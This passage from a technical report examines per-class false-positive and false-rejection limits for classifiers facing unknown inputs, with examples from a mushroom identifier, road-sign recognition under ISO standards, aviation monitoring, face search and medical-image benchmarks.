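Without the correction, the classifier met both caps by mislabeling almost every member of the third class. The correction nearly eliminated this problem. On satellite images with about 8% wrong labels, the corrected method met caps of 20% and 10% on average, while ordinary logistic regression exceeded them by 67 and 32 percentage points.

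The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true species, not on the photograph. This fails if people mislabel blurred pictures more often. The method also assumes that the logistic model can describe how the classes differ. In a two-class simulation that violated the second assumption, the average error was about 6% instead of the intended 5%, and larger training sets hardly helped.

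Both methods target the cap itself, so an individual classifier can easily exceed it. Zhang and colleagues also ran an older two-class method designed to stay under the cap in 95% of runs. With 10,000 training examples and the true mislabelling rates supplied, it averaged an error of 3.9% against a cap of 5%, and misclassified 32% of the other class instead of 28%. That margin is worth the extra errors in the other class when the system must not exceed the cap.

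### Extending the caps to unknown inputs

All these limits apply only to known classes. A classifier can recognise 98% of death caps and still call every unknown mushroom a chanterelle, because neither the objective nor the limits cover unknown mushrooms.

To include them, the developer has to add "unknown" as a possible answer, collect examples of unknown inputs, and cap the rate at which they get each name. If βₖ is the cap for name *k*, the problem becomes

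$$\min_\phi \sum_j w_j R_j(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_k(\phi) \le \beta_k, \quad R_j(\phi) \le \alpha_j$$

The sum covers the known classes. The first set of caps limits the per-class false-positive rates, for example to 0.1% for the chanterelle and 5% for the other two classes. The second set limits missed members of chosen known classes, such as the death cap. Tian and Feng give the mathematics for a more general version of their method, which caps individual confusions between classes. If unknown inputs count as one more class, labelling an unknown input as a chanterelle is such a confusion. Their experiments don't cover this version, so its performance on unknown inputs is an open question.

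A classifier that rejects everything meets every cap on false names, so the developer has to cap false rejections too or keep them in the objective. These caps can conflict. If the total-variation distance between the distributions of chanterelle photographs and unknown-mushroom photographs is 0.9, a classifier that calls at most 1% of the unknown mushrooms chanterelles will miss at least 9% of the real chanterelles.

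In Simić's experiment, such a cap held closely on new inputs of the same kind. A neural network scored small samples of numbers to decide whether they came from a normal distribution, and the non-normal samples served as the unknown inputs. Simić ranked each new sample's score among the scores of 32,625 non-normal samples kept out of training, and accepted the sample as normal only if its score was in the top 5% or the top 1%. On new samples of the same kind, the false-positive rates were 5.3% and 1.0%. The stricter cap raised the share of normal samples that the test missed from 10% to 20%.

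Simić then tested the cap on four groups of distributions from the statistical literature. It held in three. In the fourth, which differed from the distributions used in training, it failed for samples of 90 and 100 numbers. A cap fitted to one collection of unknown mushrooms could likewise fail when foragers find species outside that collection.

### A cap on the share of wrong names

A developer can instead cap the share of assigned labels that are wrong. Mary-Huard and colleagues call this share the multiclass false discovery rate. Their method labels as many members of the classes of interest as possible without exceeding the cap.

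Mary-Huard and colleagues show that a fixed threshold, such as accepting only photographs whose best class has a probability of at least 0.9 under a 10% cap, is stricter than necessary because the cap applies to the average chance of error. Suppose five photographs have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.78. Their chances of being wrong average 9.2%, so the classifier may name all five, while the fixed threshold accepts only three. The method sorts the inputs by probability and accepts them from the highest down until the average chance of error reaches the cap. In simulations with a cap of 5%, the resulting threshold was sometimes below 0.5, and the fixed threshold left about twice as many inputs unnamed as this method did.

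If only some classes matter, the best rule also depends on the total probability of those classes. It accepts an input more readily if the input almost certainly belongs to one of them, even if it isn't clear which. Mary-Huard and colleagues applied this rule to measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes, in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. They were interested in two of the four classes, those in which leaf and seed differed. Assigning each location to its most likely class put 15,801 locations in these two classes, and a cap of 10% reduced that to 13,065. The true classes weren't known, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors stayed within the cap.

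An average over all names is a poor safety limit for the mushroom identifier. The identifier accepts 8,550 known mushrooms under the right name, so a 5% cap would let it give wrong names to 450 unknown ones. If it labelled all 450 as chanterelles, the harm would be 45,000 units. The calculation also requires probabilities that account for unknown inputs, as the extended Chow's rule does.

Capping the share of "chanterelle" labels that are wrong is better, but a 1% cap allows 76 false chanterelles in the wood with 8,000 real ones and none in the wood with 80. A cap on the per-class false-positive rate allows 30 in each wood. A developer who needs to limit both the share of wrong labels and the number of poisonings should set both caps and use whichever threshold is stricter where people will use the identifier.

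## Per-class limits in safety-critical systems

A system is safety-critical if its errors can injure or kill people. Examples include software that reads road signs for an automated car and software that sorts medical scans. The mushroom identifier needs a strict limit on false chanterelles, but it has only three classes. A road-sign reader has dozens, and a face-search system can have millions.

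### Reasons for a limit on each class

Different classes lead to different actions. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) derives safety requirements for a camera system that recognises road signs. If the system mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may brake for no reason and the vehicle behind may hit it. If it mistakes the same object for a deer warning sign, the car will probably only slow down a little. By the harm formula in the previous section, the two classes need different limits.

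An overall rate can also hide a high rate in one class. The images in Hawkins's example cover 43 classes of sign. Suppose one classifier assigns 3% of unknown objects to "stop" and 0.02% to each of the other 42 classes, while a second spreads its errors evenly across all 43. Both assign a class to about 3.8% of unknown objects, but the first produces more than thirty times as many false stop signs.

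The third reason is that an overall rate moves when the mix of inputs changes. Label shift does this to false rejections, and a change in the unknown inputs does it to false positives. Limits on rate (b) protect against the second kind of change, because the overall rate is a weighted average of those rates and can't exceed the highest of them:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k q_k\, b_k \le \max_k b_k$$

In the original mushroom test, the rates under (b) were 5% for chanterelle, 10% for fly agaric and 30% for death cap, and the overall rate was 9%. If the best class were death cap for 50% of the unknown mushrooms, chanterelle for 30% and fly agaric for 20%, the overall rate would rise to 18.5% even though the three rates stayed the same. If the developer had limited each of the three rates to 9%, the overall rate could not exceed 9% however these shares changed. Limits on rate (a) don't provide this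 guarantee, and limits on rate (b) no longer provide it if new unknown species resemble a known one more closely than those in the test did.

### Objections and what a developer can do about them

Many small limits on rate (a) can add up to a large total. The simplest remedy is to cap the total as well. Limits on rate (b) also avoid the problem, but they need far more test data for classes that the classifier rarely assigns.

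Limits are harder to set for rare classes, which may have too few examples to support one. In Hawkins's example, the data contained too few signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merged these into one class. The merged class may have enough examples to support a limit, and if the car slows down in the same way for deer and for wild horses, merging their signs doesn't make it less safe. The developer of the mushroom identifier couldn't merge the chanterelle with the death cap, however few photographs there were of either. Hawkins describes the merger as a way to balance the dataset, but for setting limits, the better test is whether the merged classes call for the same action.

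The lack of data also matters less for false positives than for false rejections. Under rate (a), a tester doesn't need many pictures of a rare sign to measure how often a sign reader wrongly reports it, but does need them to measure how many real ones the threshold rejects.

Rejecting inputs also creates danger, because a person or another system must then handle them. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), describes levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a "fallback-ready user" must be able to take over when needed. If such a car passes 100 signs an hour, rejects 5% of them and hands over control each time, the user, who may be reading, has to take the wheel five times an hour.

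A hospital has a similar problem. Suppose its software reads 1,000 scans a day, of which 10 show a condition absent from training:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scans rejected | 5% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar scans rejected | 90% | 95% |
| Scans sent to a doctor each day | 59 | 208 |
| Unfamiliar scans among them | 9 | 9.5 |

The strict threshold catches one more unfamiliar scan every two days but sends the doctor about 150 more scans every day. If the doctor then spends less time on each scan, the strict threshold could make patients less safe.

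A developer can cap false rejections as well as false positives, though there may be no classifier that meets both caps. Making rejections less disruptive also helps. In Hawkins's design, the camera sees the same sign in many successive frames, and a separate decision component can wait until it has enough evidence to act. An "unknown" in one frame then delays the decision by a fraction of a second and disturbs nobody. The car needs the handover, or a stop at the roadside, only if the sign remains unclear and the car can't continue safely without reading it.

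The most serious objection to per-class limits is that the harm of an error often depends more on the situation than on the class. Falsely detecting a stop sign on an empty street wastes a few seconds, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind it can cause a crash. Suppose a car makes ten such errors in town, at 1 unit of harm each, and one on a motorway, at 100 units. Eliminating six of the town errors cuts the class's false positives from 11 to 5, but reduces the harm only from 110 units to 104.

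No limit on the class "stop sign" can fix this, because all eleven errors count equally towards it. The developer has to start from the hazard, needless braking in front of other traffic, and limit how often it happens. The limit for the class follows from this hazard limit, and may be stricter on motorways than in town. The hazard limit also allows for safeguards outside the classifier. Hawkins mentions, for example, that a car could use its GPS position to judge how likely a stop sign is there.

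### From a hazard to a class in driving

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a camera or an algorithm can't perceive the surroundings correctly. Two of its examples concern inputs like those in this report. In one, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. In the other, a system can't handle an uncommon road sign because the developers left it out of the system's specification.

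The first example is a false positive for the class "vehicle", but the standard defines its limits in terms of hazards. It uses two terms for them:

- An acceptance criterion expresses what level of risk is reasonable. It may be a maximum number of incidents per hour, or one accident in so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.
- A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

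The standard's examples use the placeholders "X km" and "Y hour" instead of specific numbers. The standard also has a clause on evaluating the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody has identified yet, which would include many unknown inputs.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to machine learning. It includes guidance on restricting wrong outputs and on designing metrics and thresholds. But ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk aren't possible, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. Each project team must therefore make its own argument that its system is safe. Hazard analysis is left to ISO 21448 and to ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

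*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes unpredictable behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs as one of the risks that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. It proposes a monitor that checks the AI component's behaviour against formal rules while the car is running and can trigger a move to a safe state. Such a monitor limits the consequences of an error, whatever its class.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level 3 systems. That translation would produce a limit for each class.

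#### A limit for stop signs

Hawkins's example shows how the translation could work for one class. A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The developers then use the camera's frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking to work out how many frames the decision component needs and how far from the sign it needs them. The resulting requirement is that the system correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

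Another requirement covers false detections. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must avoid a false stop sign in more than 99% of frames, which is a false-positive rate below 1%. It could also forbid only false detections that the component gives a probability above 99%, with no limit on less confident ones. The first meaning fits the other requirement better.

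A false-positive rate per frame is hard to translate into the risk that a car will brake for a stop sign that isn't there. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% allows 18 false detections a minute. If the car braked only after five false detections in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of error in all five frames of any given run would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the true risk could be far higher. Counting misclassified objects instead of frames would avoid this problem.

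Such a count can start from the hazard, as it does for missed signs. With invented figures, the steps are these:

1. The safety analysis allows one needless stop in 100,000 miles.
2. The car passes ten objects per mile that could be taken for a sign, or a million objects in that distance. Without other safeguards, it may therefore take one object in a million for a stop sign.
3. A check against a map blocks 99% of the false stop signs, so the classifier's own limit is one in 10,000.

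By the rule of three, confirming the limit takes three million objects without the map check and 30,000 with it. The looser limit is justified only if the map check works as well on objects the classifier misclassifies as on other objects. Boards near junctions could break that assumption, because a stop sign is plausible there.

Later in Hawkins's example, the separate requirements disappear into one number. The machine-learning requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. Hawkins says that the developers must justify why this threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, and this would be difficult for false detections. Precision, the share of reported stop signs that are real, depends on how common stop signs are in the test. Suppose the component detects 95% of stop signs and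 the test has 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without:

| False detections per frame without a sign | Precision in the test | Precision with 1,000,000 frames without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 2% |

Average precision covers many thresholds, but like precision at a single threshold, it depends on the mix of frames in the test. A component could therefore produce five times the allowed number of false detections and still score high in a test with many stop signs. A limit on false positives has to remain a separate requirement through the final test.

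The example's roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, but the car is meant for British ones, so the developers removed signs that don't exist in Britain. Those images would have been useful for testing how often the classifier assigns an unfamiliar sign to a known class.

### Aviation rules in preparation

Aviation regulators have long set failure limits by how severe the effects would be. Under the certification rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure may occur, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests cannot confirm such a rate directly, because by the rule of three that would take three billion hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead argue from the design, for example by showing that several independent parts would have to fail together. A classifier on board could have a much looser limit, provided that other equipment catches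 its mistakes.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is still preparing its rules for machine learning, which it is basing on its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Its first formal proposal contains specifications for trustworthy AI that are meant to apply across aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to extend this general framework to the regulations for particular domains. Limits for specific tasks, such as recognising a runway or another aircraft, would fit more naturally into that second stage.

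Work in aviation relies on monitoring during flight to handle unfamiliar inputs. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by the regulator EASA and the aircraft neural-network developer Daedalean, treats out-of-distribution inputs as part of the safety assessment and covers runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other aircraft. Engineers have since flight-tested a monitor that watches several operating conditions and detects out-of-distribution inputs, which they designed with EASA's guidance in mind.

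Such a monitor checks whether the system is still working under the conditions it was designed for. It gives no class name, so its alarms alone can't show whether the classifier stays within the limit for any class. A developer could combine the monitor with per-class limits by recording which class the classifier would have named each time the monitor failed to raise an alarm on an unfamiliar input. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that safety assurance has to deal with novel situations throughout a system's life. Records from actual flights would help with this, because they contain unfamiliar inputs that no one thought to include in the tests.

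### Face search with millions of classes

In a face search, software compares one photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and returns those who match closely enough. Every enrolled person is a known class, and a photograph of anyone else is an unknown input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests such software and publishes two error rates. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) writes them as

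$$\text{FPIR}(N, T), \qquad \text{FNIR}(N, R, T)$$

where *N* is the number of people enrolled, *T* the threshold and *R* the number of candidates examined. The false-positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one match above the threshold. It is the overall false-positive rate under another name. The false-negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that miss the right person.

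The best systems have low rates of both misses and false alarms. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of enrolled people at a false-positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001, or one false alarm per thousand searches.

Limits for each person would be impractical. NIST's largest test has a gallery of 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face-recognition software. If such a gallery had an FPIR of 0.001, and each false alarm named one person, the average person would be falsely named in about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of searches. Confirming that rate for a single person would take about 36 billion searches without a false match to that person. A looser limit of one in a million per person would be easier to test but useless, because a search could then return 12 false matches on average.

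However, people differ in how often others are mistaken for them. In 1998, George Doddington and colleagues described this pattern in speaker recognition and named the types of speaker after animals. "Sheep" are ordinary speakers whom the system recognises well, and "goats" are hard to recognise. The system easily mistakes other speakers for "lambs", while "wolves" are easily mistaken for other speakers. A lamb corresponds to a known class with an unusually high false-positive rate, and a wolf to an unknown input that many classes accept. An average over all speakers hides both. A developer who has found the lambs can give them a stricter threshold without setting a limit for everyone.

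False-positive limits for groups of people are a workable compromise. In a 2019 study of demographic effects in face recognition, NIST found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. The difference in false-positive rates depended heavily on the algorithm, and some algorithms built to search galleries showed hardly any.

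An overall false-positive rate can conceal a tenfold difference between groups. Suppose 90% of searches concern people in group A, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and 10% concern people in group B, with a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.095%, so the system meets a limit of 0.1% even though the rate for group B is five times the limit. At an airport where half of the travellers belong to group B, the same system would exceed the limit, with an overall rate of 0.275%. A limit of 0.1% for each group would prevent both problems, and testing it would take only about 3,000 searches per group if there were no false alarms.

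In the mushroom example, the harm to a forager depends on which name the classifier gives, so each name needs its own limit. In a face search at an airport, the unknown input is the traveller, who is harmed if a false match leads police to stop them. The limits must therefore apply to these groups of travellers, regardless of which enrolled person they are mistaken for. If police instead use the match to investigate the enrolled person, that person bears the harm, and a limit for each enrolled person makes sense again.

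Small differences in error rates between demographic groups have become a selling point. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced that NIST's latest results placed it in the "top tier" for fairness in false-positive identification. This is the company's own summary of the results. A ranking doesn't include the error rate for each group, so it can't show whether the software would meet a limit that an airport or a court might set.

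### Unfamiliar conditions in medical images

The clearest medical example of false positives collecting under one name comes from OpenMIBOOD, the set of benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues. They trained three classifiers on medical images and tested 24 scores for rejecting unfamiliar ones. None of the scores required retraining the networks. The three classifiers had these tasks:

- The first sorted small crops from microscope slides into dividing cells, cells that only look as if they were dividing, and crops of neither kind. The closest unfamiliar images came from other cancers, in humans and dogs.
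- The second recognised ten surgical instruments, or the absence of one, in videos of gallbladder operations. The closest unfamiliar images showed other instruments, including those of a robot operating on pigs' kidneys.
- The third separated brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of people with normal cognition. The closest unfamiliar images included scans with strokes and brain tumours.

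The second classifier often labeled the robot's instruments "grasper". Its softmax probability for that label averaged 94% on these images from the robot operations, compared with 79% on familiar images given the same label. The robot images labeled "grasper" lay mostly near the graspers in the network's feature space, and Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier tends to use "grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

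A separate threshold for graspers wouldn't solve this. The false graspers usually score higher than the real ones, so any softmax threshold low enough to keep most real graspers would also accept most of the false ones. Scores based on softmax probabilities or logits had an average AUROC of 0.34 on these images, which is worse than guessing. A limit on false graspers would at least expose the failure before the software reached an operating theatre. To meet it, the developers would need a different score or network.

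The results for the closest unfamiliar images show how much the score matters. AUROC is given for each benchmark, and FPR95 is the average over all three:

| Score | Microscope slides | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 92% |
| Maximum logit | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 92% |
| OpenMax | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer of features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51% |
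| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12% |

The maximum logit did well on everyday photographs but does no better than chance on two of the three benchmarks. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that results on such photographs are a poor guide to choosing a method in medicine.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the strong result in the last row may be misleading. The early layers of a network respond to simple features such as colours and edges, which change with the scanner or the way a laboratory stains its slides. The method separated unfamiliar images almost perfectly when they came from another species and another scanner, but did much worse on a different cancer from the same species, scanner and institution. A hospital would face the harder case whenever it scanned a patient with an unfamiliar disease on its usual machine.

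The method also had an advantage in the test because it uses unfamiliar examples to weight the layers, and these tuning examples came from the same collections as the test examples, though the images were different. A condition absent from both sets of examples would be a more demanding test.

For the brain scans, the dangerous label is probably "cognitively normal". The classifier's outputs for that class were nearly identical for familiar scans and for scans with stroke damage, so a doctor gets no warning from the probability. The label may be correct, because a person can have a stroke and keep normal cognition, but harm arises if someone reads it as a sign that the brain is healthy. As with healthy tissue in the mouse-liver study, this one class needs a strict false-positive limit, which depends on what the reader will do next.

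Some labels for unfamiliar images are harmless or even correct. The instrument classifier was also very confident when it labelled pictures of growths in the bowel "no instrument". If the picture contains no instrument, the label is right, but it still counts as an error in a test that only separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Similarly, the closest unfamiliar images in the brain benchmark include CT scans of people from the same study as the familiar MRI scans. These people either have Alzheimer's disease or don't, so their scans are unusual examples of known classes rather than unknown inputs.

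To check a limit on "cognitively normal", a tester would have to leave such cases out and count the remaining errors separately for each condition. A limit of 1% would require about 300 stroke scans and another 300 tumour scans, with none of them wrongly labelled "cognitively normal".
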